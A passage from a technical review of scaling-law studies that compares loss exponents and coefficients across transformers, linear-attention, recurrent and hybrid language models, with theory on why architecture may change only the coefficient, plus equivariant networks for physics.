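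The fits by Shen and colleagues are not precise enough to rank the exponents. They used a learning rate of 0.0003 at every size, although the best rate normally falls as models grow. The recommended sizes are also inconsistent. For TNL, the best model size grows as C^0.647 and the best amount of text as C^0.468, where C is compute. Because compute is proportional to the product of the two, these exponents should add up to about 1, but they add up to 1.115. If the compute budget grew a hundredfold, the recommended run would therefore need about 170 times the compute.

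Shen and colleagues also report that the linear models are more sensitive than LLaMA to the ratio of width to depth. If so, a sweep with one shape per size could put the linear models' curves too high. But the evidence is mixed. Replacing 24 layers with 8 wider ones in a billion-parameter model raised perplexity on one test set by 31% for cosFormer2 and 25% for LLaMA.

The models differed more in retrieval than in loss. In the retrieval test, a model must find a fact hidden in a long text. At 7 billion parameters, LLaMA scored about twice as high as HGRN2 and nearly three times as high as TNL, although both linear models did better on commonsense questions. Shen and colleagues attribute the retrieval gap to the linear models' fixed-size state. A comparison by average loss would have favoured the linear models and missed this weakness.

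### A separate frontier for each architecture

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, avoided several of these problems by building IsoFLOP profiles for each architecture. They trained over 500 models on the Pile, a large text collection, at eight compute budgets from 4 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and counted operations separately for each type of layer. They criticize comparing architectures at the same parameter count or with the same amount of training text, because architectures differ in their compute per step and in their best model size.

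The sweep included a modern transformer, the recurrent model Mamba, two versions of Hyena (which uses long convolutions) and four hybrids that mix layer types. At the same compute, the hybrids reached the lowest perplexity, up to 20% below the best of the transformer, Hyena and Mamba baselines, or about 0.22 lower in loss. But two of the hybrids contained mixtures of experts and the baseline transformer did not, so mixing layer types may not account for the whole 20%.

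The more direct test varied only the share of attention layers in a Hyena hybrid. A share of 25% gave the lowest perplexity at every budget tested, and the hybrids beat both pure Hyena and the pure transformer. This is strong evidence for combining attention and convolution, at least in this range. Poli and colleagues also found that training a smaller-than-optimal model on more text hurt the hybrids less than the transformer, which is useful because smaller models take less compute to run.

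The order of the layers had a smaller effect. Across twelve arrangements of a 750-million-parameter model with equal numbers of Hyena and attention layers, perplexity ranged from 9.25 to 9.52. That is a difference of about 0.03 in loss, not much more than the variation between seeds. Alternating the two layer types gave the highest perplexity, yet Poli and colleagues used that arrangement as their default in the other experiments. Better arrangements might therefore have widened the hybrids' lead a little.

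They set the learning rate by model size, from about 0.0009 at 70 million parameters to 0.0002 at 7 billion, and used the same values for every architecture. This is better than using one rate for all sizes, but it doesn't adjust for differences between architectures. They also found that raising the batch size partway along an IsoFLOP profile made the larger models look worse than they were and moved the apparent optimum to a smaller size, so they kept the batch size fixed within each budget, except for the very smallest models.

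The ranking also depended on the data. Poli and colleagues trained four of the architectures on sequences of single bytes, including DNA, at budgets from 8 × 10^18 to 8 × 10^19 FLOP. The transformer did worst at every budget, with higher perplexity than even pure Hyena and Mamba. An advantage measured with one tokenizer on one kind of text may not carry over to other tokenizers or other data.

Some of the researchers had designed Hyena, which could have affected how well they set up each architecture. The paper presents the comparison mainly in plots and does not list a loss exponent for each architecture, so its results are more useful for ranking the architectures at the tested budgets than for extrapolating beyond them.

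Poli and colleagues also tested an alternative to scaling sweeps that takes less compute. They trained 21 very small designs, each in minutes, on six artificial tasks, such as recalling which value went with which key or copying selected tokens. For successive versions of Hyena, average accuracy on these tasks was linearly related to perplexity in the full sweep, and a pair of Mamba designs showed the same pattern. The relation was noisier between different types of architecture, so the tasks are better for refining a design than for choosing between a transformer and a recurrent model.

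### Sweeps since 2024

Poli and colleagues called their study the largest scaling analysis of new architectures at the time. Beck and colleagues have since trained more models, but of only two architectures. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models (2025)* compares the transformer, Mamba and hybrids at four sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters. It fits a parabola at each of five compute budgets, from 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP. A parabola has three unknowns, so four sizes leave only one extra point for checking the fit.

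*Every Attention Matters (2025)*, a developer's report on a family of hybrid models, varies the number of linear attention layers before each full attention layer. In its fitted curves, the hybrids have lower training loss than full attention throughout, and seven linear layers per full one worked well at high compute budgets. The developers used this ratio in one of their models and four to one in a smaller one. At seven to one, 12.5% of the attention layers use full attention, half the share that Poli and colleagues found best. The two results do not directly conflict, because the linear layers are of a different type and the report compares only training loss.

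More recent work tests closely related designs on denser grids. Merrill and colleagues compare a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures (2026)* measures a transformer and six hybrids at four sizes and six token budgets.

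## Do modern recurrent and hybrid models scale better than transformers?

Modern recurrent and hybrid models often reach a lower loss than transformers for the same compute, but there is little evidence that their loss falls faster as compute grows. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, mainly because its layers need fewer operations. Merrill and colleagues found that a hybrid also learns more from each token than a transformer does. A study from June 2026 found almost no difference in loss between hybrids and a full-attention transformer. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies hold different things equal.

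### xLSTM and the cost of attention

The xLSTM models in this comparison replace attention with mLSTM layers, whose state is a matrix. At each token, a learned gate shrinks every entry of the matrix by the same factor, and the layer then adds an association between a key vector and a value vector. As in a transformer, these layers alternate with feed-forward layers.

Beck and colleagues compared transformers and xLSTMs at compute budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, with a context of 8,192 tokens. Their main plot of loss against compute uses the 31 transformer runs and 35 xLSTM runs with fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. The xLSTM frontier has lower loss than the transformer frontier over the whole range. In the other 606 runs, which vary model size at fixed compute, xLSTM again had lower loss at each budget. Its loss was also lower at contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and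 the gap grew with context length.

The best xLSTM and transformer models of the same size had about the same loss. But the xLSTM used fewer operations per token, so the same compute budget could train a larger model on a similar amount of text. Beck and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation for xLSTM's lead. Taken literally, their results suggest that xLSTM also learns slightly more per token, because a transformer of equal size needs a bigger budget and would have seen more text to reach about the same loss. Both patterns are approximate, so this is weak evidence.

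If xLSTM leads mainly because its layers use less compute, its lead should shrink as models get wider, because attention then takes up a smaller share of a transformer's operations, as in the sweep by Shen and colleagues. At a context of 8,192 tokens, this effect alone would reduce xLSTM's compute multiplier by roughly 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, if depth grows in proportion to width.

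The fitted slopes are consistent with that. At 22 tokens per parameter, loss falls with an exponent of 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, and the transformer's exponent is slightly larger at all five ratios where Beck and colleagues fitted both models. These exponents imply that xLSTM's multiplier falls by 5 to 14% per tenfold increase in compute. The differences are close to the rounding of the published figures, but they are not evidence that xLSTM has the steeper curve.

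The baseline transformer follows the Llama 2 design from 2023, in which every layer attends to the whole context. Many newer transformers use sliding-window attention in most layers, where each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. A narrow window removes much of the computation that xLSTM avoids, so xLSTM's lead over such a model would probably be smaller.

Both architectures were trained with settings taken from xLSTM 7B, including a momentum of 0.99 for AdamW instead of the usual 0.9. Beck and colleagues tuned the learning rate at selected sizes for the fixed-compute runs, but full tuning at every size would have taken too much compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a compute multiplier of 1.5 changes the loss by only 2%, or about 0.05 at a loss of 2.5. Poor settings for the transformer could therefore explain part of a lead that size.

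Three of the five authors list an affiliation with NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and two of them helped design the architecture. The result may still be right, but a test by an independent group with a transformer recipe would be stronger. In the study's favour, the best size for its transformers grows with compute at almost the same rate as in independent work by Porian and colleagues, although this agreement doesn't show how low the loss should be.

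Beck and colleagues measured only loss and speed, and average loss can hide a weakness in retrieval, as it did for the linear models of Shen and colleagues. Merrill and colleagues tested released models on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. At 4,096 tokens, xLSTM 7B scored 28.6 and the transformer Olmo 3 7B scored 94.9, but xLSTM had trained on different data and a third as much text. Falcon Mamba, a recurrent model trained on about as much text as Olmo 3, scored 68.2 at 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, it scored 4.7 and Olmo 3 scored 78.3. These comparisons are not controlled, but they fit the earlier evidence that a fixed-size state makes retrieval harder.

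### Olmo Hybrid's scaling curves

Keeping some attention layers is one way to address that weakness. Olmo Hybrid has one attention layer for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, which erases old information before it writes. In its standard form, the state S changes at token t as

S_t = α_t·S_(t−1)·(I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + β_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

where k_t is a key vector of length 1 and v_t is the value to store under it. The gate α_t shrinks the whole state, and β_t sets how much of the value already stored under k_t the layer removes. With β_t = 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. Merrill and colleagues double the erasing term, so the layer can also reverse the sign of a stored value. On artificial tasks, this helped models keep track of a state through many updates.

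They fitted loss surfaces to a transformer, a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers, and the hybrid. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the hybrid's data coefficient B was 83.7, with a 95% interval from 80.2 to 87.1. The transformer's was 94.9, and its interval does not overlap the hybrid's.

The difference of 12% looks small, but the data term is B/D^0.22. For the two architectures to have equal data terms, the ratio of their token counts must be

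(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.134^4.55 ≈ 1.8

The transformer therefore needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to reduce its data term to the same level. Calculated from the ends of the two intervals, this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 3.0. Merrill and colleagues write that reducing a coefficient by some factor saves the same factor in resources, but this would be true only if the exponent were 1.

This result depends on the assumption that all three architectures have the same exponents. When the exponents are free, the data coefficients are nearly equal, at 83.5 for the transformer and 81.7 for the hybrid, and much of the difference appears in the other parameters instead. A fit with fixed exponents therefore can't show whether the hybrid's curve is steeper. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the five measurements from each run as independent.

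The fixed-exponent fit also gives the transformer an irreducible loss about 0.03 lower than the hybrid's. Taken at face value, the two compute-optimal curves then cross between 2 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on which of the paper's two slightly different sets of coefficients we use. This is not a reliable forecast, because the intervals for the irreducible losses overlap. But the fit that gives the clearest evidence for the hybrid doesn't support a permanent lead for it.

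For predictions at larger scales, Merrill and colleagues used the fits with free exponents. The table shows the lowest predicted loss at each budget.

| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet only | Hybrid | 95% interval for hybrid minus transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.76 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
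| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

The largest runs in the fit used about 10^21 FLOP, and at that scale and above, the interval for the hybrid's lead includes zero. The lead in loss shrinks with compute, but so does the reducible loss. Converting the gaps in loss to compute with the transformer's curve gives a multiplier of roughly 1.7 at 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, so the hybrid's curve is better described as lower than as steeper. Merrill and colleagues report savings that grow as the target loss falls, but any growth over this range is too small to see in the rounded losses.

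Wang and colleagues compared a similar pair of architectures and found less than half this lead at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and they predicted almost none at 10^21. The hybrid's lead at small budgets is therefore better established than the size of that lead.

### Savings in tokens

Merrill and colleagues also project how many tokens each architecture needs at a given model size to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in their runs. The last column below repeats the calculation with their fixed-exponent coefficients.

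| Parameters | Tokens the transformer needs | Tokens per parameter | Projected saving | 95% interval | Saving with fixed exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 776.5 billion | 777 | 1.32 times | 0.67 to 4.02 | 1.3 times |
| 3 billion | 90.0 billion | 30 | 1.57 times | 1.11 to 2.50 | 1.4 times |
| 7 billion | 35.1 billion | 5 | 1.68 times | 0.91 to 3.47 | 1.5 times |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 0.13 | 1.89 times | 0.71 to 5.81 | 1.5 times |

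The projected saving rises from 1.3 to 1.9 times as models get larger, mostly because the larger models would be trained on very little text for their size. The target loss is the same in every row, and a transformer with 70 billion parameters would reach it after about one token for every eight parameters, far less than in normal training. With so little text, most of the reducible loss comes from the data term, where the hybrid does better. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how much a large hybrid would save in a normal training run.

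Only the interval for 3 billion parameters excludes a saving factor of 1, which would mean no saving. With fixed exponents, the saving hardly changes from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

### The run with 7 billion parameters

A full-size training run provides more direct evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid 7B on about 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer trained on about the same number. The hybrid reached the transformer's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. It reached the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with 49% fewer. Across six other benchmarks, the reduction in tokens ranged from 19% to 58%.

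Using fewer tokens also saved training time. Gated DeltaNet layers have more parameters than the attention layers they replace, so swapping them in without other changes would have increased the model from 6.8 to 7.7 billion parameters. The researchers removed two of the 32 heads (parallel units within each layer) and narrowed the model, which reduced it to 7.0 billion. In early tests, this model trained slightly faster than the transformer, at about 8,200 tokens per second compared with 8,000.

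The two runs also differed in training data and learning-rate schedule. The hybrid used a newer data mixture, originally made for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Better data can also reduce the number of tokens needed, so the 35% can't all be credited to Gated DeltaNet. However, the researchers saw similar trends early in training in preliminary experiments with the older mixture. The schedule may have put the hybrid at a disadvantage, because the hybrid matched the transformer's final loss while its own learning rate was still falling.

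The transformer baseline is stronger here than in the xLSTM study. Olmo 3 7B already uses sliding-window attention in three-quarters of its layers, and the hybrid replaces those layers. Most of the hybrid's training settings also come from a transformer recipe, which should favour the transformer if it favours either model.

The hybrid kept its ability to retrieve information from long texts. After the same context-extension procedure, it scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, and the transformer scored 70.9. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer led 95.8 to 92.8.

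### Seven architectures with almost the same loss

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, researchers at Tsinghua University and OpenBMB compared a full-attention transformer with six hybrids that alternated full attention with a more efficient layer. Three hybrids used sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and the other three used recurrent layers (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet).

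The researchers trained models with 15 to 104 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter with a context of 16,000 tokens. They fitted a sum of two power laws, without an irreducible loss, to the three smallest sizes and checked it on the fourth. They then used the fit to predict results at 480 million parameters and tested the prediction by training the full-attention model and the 128-token-window hybrid at that size.

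The predicted loss curves of all seven architectures nearly coincide. The researchers also fitted curves to LongPPL, a form of perplexity designed to track long-context ability, measured on government reports. After little training, the architectures differed widely in LongPPL, and the hybrid with the 2,048-token window did especially badly. With more training, all the hybrids approached the level of full attention.

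Another experiment suggests why the hybrids converge. The researchers limited either the full-attention layers or the cheaper layers of trained hybrids to about 2,048 tokens of context. Limiting full attention made long-context predictions much worse in every hybrid, while limiting the cheaper layers changed little, even when those layers were recurrent. The full-attention layers, which all the hybrids have, therefore seem to do most of the long-range retrieval.

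The type of lower-compute layer still affects how quickly full attention learns to retrieve. With a wide window, the model can often predict the next token from nearby text, so training does less to teach the full-attention layers to use text further back. The researchers call this effect "Large-Window Laziness".

### Why the studies disagree

The overlapping loss curves in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* are for models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, not the same compute. At 480 million parameters and a context of 16,000 tokens, the full-attention model needs roughly a third more operations per token than the hybrid with the 128-token window. If the two have the same loss after the same number of tokens, the hybrid is ahead on a plot of loss against compute. Beck and colleagues also found similar losses for xLSTMs and transformers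 of equal size. In both studies, layers that need less compute can explain most of the advantage.

Olmo Hybrid is harder to reconcile with these results because its advantage is that it needs fewer tokens at a given size. Part of the conflict may come from how long the models trained. The data term shrinks as text increases, so an advantage in that term becomes harder to see. For a 480-million-parameter model, the fixed-exponent coefficients of Merrill and colleagues predict that the hybrid's loss is lower by about 0.06 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.04 at 100 and 0.02 at 1,000. The June 2026 study covers only 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. A gap of 0.02 to 0.04 is easy to miss on a plot of seven curves, although it can be worth a substantial share of the training tokens.

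The proportion of attention layers probably matters less. Merrill and colleagues also tried hybrids with equal numbers of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, the mix used in the June 2026 study. At 1 billion parameters, the equal mix scored 0.674 bits per byte on benchmark text (lower is better), compared with 0.669 for the hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer and 0.682 for the transformer.

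Findings differ on how much the choice of recurrent layer matters. In the June 2026 study, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet hybrids had almost the same loss. Merrill and colleagues found that a Mamba-2 hybrid was clearly worse than a Gated DeltaNet hybrid at every size they tested. The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer from 60 to 760 million parameters but fell behind at 1 billion, where it had 0.698 bits per byte and the transformer had 0.682. That reversal rests on one size, and models with the same size label differ somewhat in their actual number of parameters. But the June 2026 study could have missed a difference that appears in larger models, because the largest models in its main fits and checks had 104 million parameters.

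Differences in test data may also contribute to the disagreement. The June 2026 study measured loss on web pages from C4, while Merrill and colleagues averaged it over eleven collections that include books, code and scientific papers. Training both types of hybrid at 1 billion parameters and scoring them on both sets of text would show how much of the disagreement comes from scale and how much from the data.

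### Scaling fits from model developers

Companies that train hybrids have also published scaling comparisons. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report on models that use Lightning Attention, fits power laws in compute to training loss, best model size and best number of training tokens. At the same compute budget, the models with Lightning Attention used more parameters and more tokens than those with ordinary attention, and reached a lower loss. Using more of both on the same budget requires fewer operations per parameter for each token, so the result supports the explanation that Beck and colleagues give for xLSTM.

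*Every Attention Matters* gives retrieval as the reason for using a hybrid. Linear attention alone matched full attention on most tasks but did worse at retrieval, and adding some full attention closed that gap. Both reports come from developers who went on to build the architecture that did better. A company that tried a hybrid and abandoned it would be less likely to publish its curves.

Kimi Linear, another hybrid, uses Kimi Delta Attention in three-quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. Gated DeltaNet shrinks all channels of a head's state by the same factor at each token, while Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each channel (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026, *Complex KDA*). It can therefore keep some information for a long time and let other information fade quickly.

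Siems and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their variant of Kimi Delta Attention performed about as well as the original and better than transformers and other linear recurrent models. This comparison is a single point on a scaling curve, so it can't show whether the lead would hold at larger scales.

The released Kimi Linear model's results are also hard to interpret. In the benchmarks of Merrill and colleagues, it scored 68.5 in mathematics and Olmo Hybrid scored 55.1, although they estimate that Kimi Linear used less than half as much training compute. But Kimi Linear is a mixture of experts with 48 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token, and it was trained on different data. Any of these differences could account for the higher score.

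Hybrids also need less memory to generate text, which gives developers a reason to choose them apart from training loss. A standard attention layer must store keys and values for every earlier token. For a context of 32,000 tokens in a model the size of Olmo 3 7B, Merrill and colleagues calculate that each layer needs 512 MiB with standard attention, 16 MiB with a more compact form of attention limited to a 4,096-token window, and about 1 MiB with Gated DeltaNet. A hybrid could therefore be the better model to deploy even if its scaling curve only matched the transformer's.

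## Does architecture change the exponent or only the coefficient?

Most comparisons so far are consistent with a change in the coefficient alone. The main exceptions are comparisons of LSTMs with transformers and a 2025 study of networks that predict forces between atoms. In both cases, the steeper curve could have a cause other than a true difference in exponents.

If two architectures have the same exponent, the compute multiplier between them is the same at every budget, but if the better one has a larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute. Suppose two architectures have the same irreducible loss and perform equally at 10^19 FLOP, but one has an exponent 10% larger. That architecture needs about 3.5 times less compute to match the loss the other reaches at 10^25 FLOP.

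### Evidence for equal exponents

Hestness and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks. But both are recurrent and carry a fixed-size state, so the match may not extend to networks that work differently.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study of machine translation by Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, as further evidence that exponents change little. Like the work of Hestness and colleagues, the study examines how loss falls with the amount of training data. The exponent for compute also depends on how loss falls with model size, so two architectures could have the same exponent for data but different exponents for compute.

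Gerami, Madani and Duraiswami (2026), in *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers*, report that linear attention scales much like ordinary attention in models that match images with captions. They trained models with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters and fitted training loss against the number of parameters N:

ordinary attention: L = 593·N^(−0.362)

linear attention: L = 376·N^(−0.332)

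The fitted curves suggest that the gap between linear and ordinary attention grows with size. Linear attention's loss is 5% higher at the smallest size and 14% higher at the largest. To match ordinary attention, it would need about 1.2 times as many parameters at the smallest size and 1.5 times as many at the largest.

A bigger problem is that the batch size shrank as the models grew, from 64 to 16 to 4. In this kind of training, the model normally has to pick the right caption for each image from all the captions in the batch. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 64, or about 4.2, with 64 captions and ln 4, or about 1.4, with four, a threefold drop. The fitted losses fall by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 from the smallest model to the largest, so the easier task could explain the entire decline. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about either exponent.

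The evidence on smaller changes is better. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in exponent between transformers trained with AdamW and with stochastic gradient descent, though this comparison changes the optimizer, not the architecture. They also treat the small gap between the exponents of their modern and older transformers (0.093 and 0.089) as essentially no change. If those values are exact, the modern version's compute multiplier would still grow by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, or 1.8 times over six orders of magnitude.

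### Why the data might set the exponent

One theory links the exponent to the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2024) develop it in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. In a simple version of the argument, a model learns a smooth function from D examples and has to fill the gaps between them. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, the typical distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the loss grows as the k-th power of that distance, then

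loss ∝ D^(−k/d)

A similar argument applies to parameters if each additional parameter lets the model describe one more small region of the input space. High-dimensional data therefore produce a shallow curve for any architecture. The architecture affects the exponent through k, which depends on how smooth the function is and how well the model uses that smoothness. Architectures with the same k differ only in their coefficients.

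The quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, links the exponent to how often different skills are useful. Merrill and colleagues summarize its assumptions:

1. Predicting text consists of many separate tasks. A model has either learned a task or not, and each token requires exactly one task.
2. The frequencies of the tasks follow a power law. The k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)).
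3. A model learns tasks in order of frequency. Each one takes a fixed number of parameters, c, and a fixed number of relevant tokens, T, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens.

After a model has learned n tasks, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the tasks it hasn't learned, which falls as n^(−α). If each task takes c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/c tasks, so its reducible loss falls as N^(−α). When the amount of text, D, is the limit, the model learns only tasks that appear at least T times. The number of such tasks grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Both exponents depend only on α, which is a property of the text. c and T can vary between architectures, but they affect only the coefficients.

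The theory implies that the exponent for data should be smaller than the exponent for parameters by a definite amount. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.34 for parameters, which implies 0.25 for data, and they found 0.28. Merrill and colleagues fitted 0.252 for the parameters of their transformer, which implies 0.20 for data, and they found 0.213. Their model with only Gated DeltaNet layers matches the theory less well. Its parameter exponent of 0.183 implies 0.155 for data, but the fitted value is 0.227. This mismatch counts only slightly against the theory, because the uncertainty in these fits is large and the theory treats parameters and data separately.

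### How expressivity could lower the coefficient

Merrill and colleagues extend the quantization model to explain why their hybrid learns from fewer tokens than a transformer. They start from expressivity, the range of computations an architecture can perform. A transformer of fixed depth has trouble following a variable through many updates, while a recurrent model with a fixed-size state has trouble looking up an entry in a long list. A hybrid can do both tasks and combine them.

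They tested the combination by training small models on short programs that repeatedly swap pointers and then use one to look up an entry. After 128 swaps, the hybrid answered correctly 100% of the time, compared with 54% for the transformer and 64% for the pure Gated DeltaNet.

Ordinary text rarely asks for anything like this, so it isn't obvious why the ability should improve a language model's loss. The explanation from Merrill and colleagues adds three assumptions to the quantization model:

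1. For a given architecture, each task is either expressible or inexpressible. The probability that a task is inexpressible is ε, and it doesn't depend on how common the task is.
2. A model can learn to approximate an inexpressible task, but this may reduce the loss less than learning an expressible one.
3. The approximation may take more parameters and more relevant tokens, because the model needs a large lookup table in place of a compact procedure.

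If inexpressible tasks are harder in any of these ways, an architecture with a smaller ε has lower loss for a given amount of data. The new architecture may also do better on tasks the old one could express, because it uses fewer parameters for lookup tables and has more left for other tasks.

In the version that Merrill and colleagues consider most consistent with their fits, inexpressible tasks need more tokens, T′ instead of T, but no more parameters, and the model eventually learns them just as well. The data coefficient is then proportional to

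(1 − ε)·T^b + ε·T′^b, with b = α/(α+1)

A smaller ε lowers this coefficient but doesn't change the exponent b or the irreducible loss. The gap in loss therefore shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, while the saving in tokens stays constant.

As a rough calculation, suppose the hybrid can express every task, b is 0.22, and the transformer's data coefficient is 13% larger, as in the fixed-exponent fit. If the transformer can't express 10% of tasks, each of those would have to take about 48 times as many tokens to learn. If it can't express 5%, each would have to take about 370 times as many. Nobody has measured the share of inexpressible tasks or their extra token requirement for real text.

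The prediction that exponents stay the same depends on treating all inexpressible tasks alike. If rarer tasks are instead harder for a particular architecture, the k-th task might need a number of parameters proportional to k^γ. Learning n tasks then takes about n^(1+γ) parameters, and the loss falls as N^(−α/(1+γ)), which gives that architecture a smaller exponent. The same framework can therefore produce either result, depending on how the number of parameters a task needs varies with its rarity.

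The measurements also don't settle whether architecture changes the exponent. When Merrill and colleagues let all the parameters of the fit vary, the 95% interval for the parameter exponent was 0.14 to 0.34 for the transformer and 0.15 to 0.27 for the hybrid. They describe the exponents as statistically indistinguishable, but the intervals are wide enough that the exponents could still differ by a large amount.

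One of their experiments also conflicts with the expressivity explanation. When they stopped the recurrent layers from reversing the sign of stored values, the hybrid's accuracy on a state-tracking task with 128 updates fell from 100% to 36%. Yet at 1 billion parameters, the two versions scored almost the same on benchmark text, 0.669 bits per byte with sign reversal and 0.667 without. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that some other benefit of Gated DeltaNet may explain its better scaling, although even the restricted version might have an advantage in expressivity. The Mamba-2 hybrid's weaker results do fit the theory, since Mamba-2 can't track state in this way.

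### Networks with built-in symmetry

In physics, researchers know some of the structure of a problem in advance. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and its energy stays the same. An equivariant network has this property by design, so for an input x and any rotation g,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

An ordinary network has to learn the same property from examples.

According to the dimension argument, building in rotations could increase the exponent. Rotations account for three of the d ways in which the input varies, and an equivariant network doesn't have to learn how its output changes along them. If d were 20, the exponent would rise from k/20 to k/17, an increase of 18%. Building in reflections changes only the coefficient, because each input has only one mirror image, so the effect is like doubling the amount of data.

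Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested built-in symmetry on simulated collisions. They compared a standard transformer with a Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar attention mechanism but represents positions and directions in a way that respects rotations, translations and reflections. Both networks received the positions of three to ten rigid objects at two moments and predicted their positions at the next.

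They trained both architectures at budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP and fitted a loss surface to each. The irreducible loss was zero in these fits because the simulation is deterministic. The table shows the exponents with their 95% intervals.

| Loss as a function of | Standard transformer | Equivariant transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.909 (0.832 to 1.03) | 0.348 (0.293 to 0.417) |
| Training tokens | 0.379 (0.256 to 0.404) | 0.734 (0.689 to 0.747) |
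| Compute, with the best balance of both | 0.268 (0.213 to 0.284) | 0.236 (0.212 to 0.267) |

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every compute budget, and their compute exponents are compatible. In this experiment, symmetry improved the coefficient without making the compute curve steeper. On the fitted curves, the standard transformer needs about 20 times as much compute to match an equivariant model trained with 10^16 FLOP, and about 9 times as much to match one trained with 10^19 FLOP.

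These figures count arithmetic operations. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. The equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently, which could erase much of the saving in practice.

The exponents for parameters and tokens differ far more than the exponents for compute. On the compute-optimal frontier, the compute exponent is αβ/(α+β), which stays the same if the parameter exponent α and the token exponent β trade places. These values are nearly swapped between the two transformers. An architecture can therefore change how loss depends on parameters and data while barely changing the compute exponent.

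Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a steeper compute curve for equivariant networks. They trained networks on 34 million samples of molecular data to predict energies and forces, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. All were message-passing networks, in which each atom exchanges information with nearby atoms at every layer.

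Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four ways of handling geometry. An unconstrained network used the relative positions of atoms directly. GemNet-OC used distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule rotates. EGNN also used vectors that rotate with the molecule, and eSEN used higher-order tensors, which can describe finer angular detail. The compute exponent was lowest for the unconstrained network, higher for the low-order equivariant networks (GemNet-OC and EGNN), and highest for eSEN. The order was the same when they measured compute in GPU-hours instead of arithmetic operations.

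Adding a penalty for violating rotational symmetry did not seem to give the benefits of an equivariant design. Augmenting the unconstrained network's inputs at test time changed its coefficient but not its exponent.

The dimension argument can explain only part of this. It predicts a single increase in the exponent when a network becomes equivariant, because every equivariant network removes the same three dimensions. The further increase with higher-order tensors must have another cause. These tensors might, for example, let the network approximate the forces more accurately between examples, which would raise k.

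Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not tune every architecture equally. They tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each one except eSEN, for which they used settings from earlier papers because it requires so much compute. They tuned models of about 1 million parameters and then increased only the width, adjusting the learning rate by a standard rule. If the best depth or settings change with size differently across architectures, the slopes will be off by different amounts.

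They also set the irreducible loss to about zero. If all the networks had the same positive irreducible loss, the curve of the network with the lowest loss would flatten most, so this choice is unlikely to have created eSEN's advantage. It could have created that advantage if only the unconstrained network had a higher irreducible loss.

The comparison within eSEN avoids most of these design differences. Raising the maximum order of its tensors from 2 to 4 also increased the exponent. This is the best evidence in the study that architecture can change the exponent, although it covers only one type of network and one kind of data.

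### What could explain the different results?

For small text models, Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. This difference is larger than any of these theories would predict if the data alone set the slope. One possible reason is an information bottleneck. If one part of a network limits how much information gets through, and that part grows too slowly as the model gets larger, then adding parameters elsewhere helps less and less, which makes the curve shallower.

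The LSTM's state could be such a bottleneck. At a width of 384, an LSTM layer passes forward 384 numbers in its memory and another 384 in its output. The smallest hybrid that Merrill and colleagues trained has the same width, but by their formulas each of its Gated DeltaNet layers stores about 262,000 numbers. The larger state could be why the newer recurrent models have slopes close to the transformer's even though their states are also fixed in size. A bottleneck would also explain why Hestness and colleagues found matching exponents, because both of their recurrent architectures had a similar restriction.

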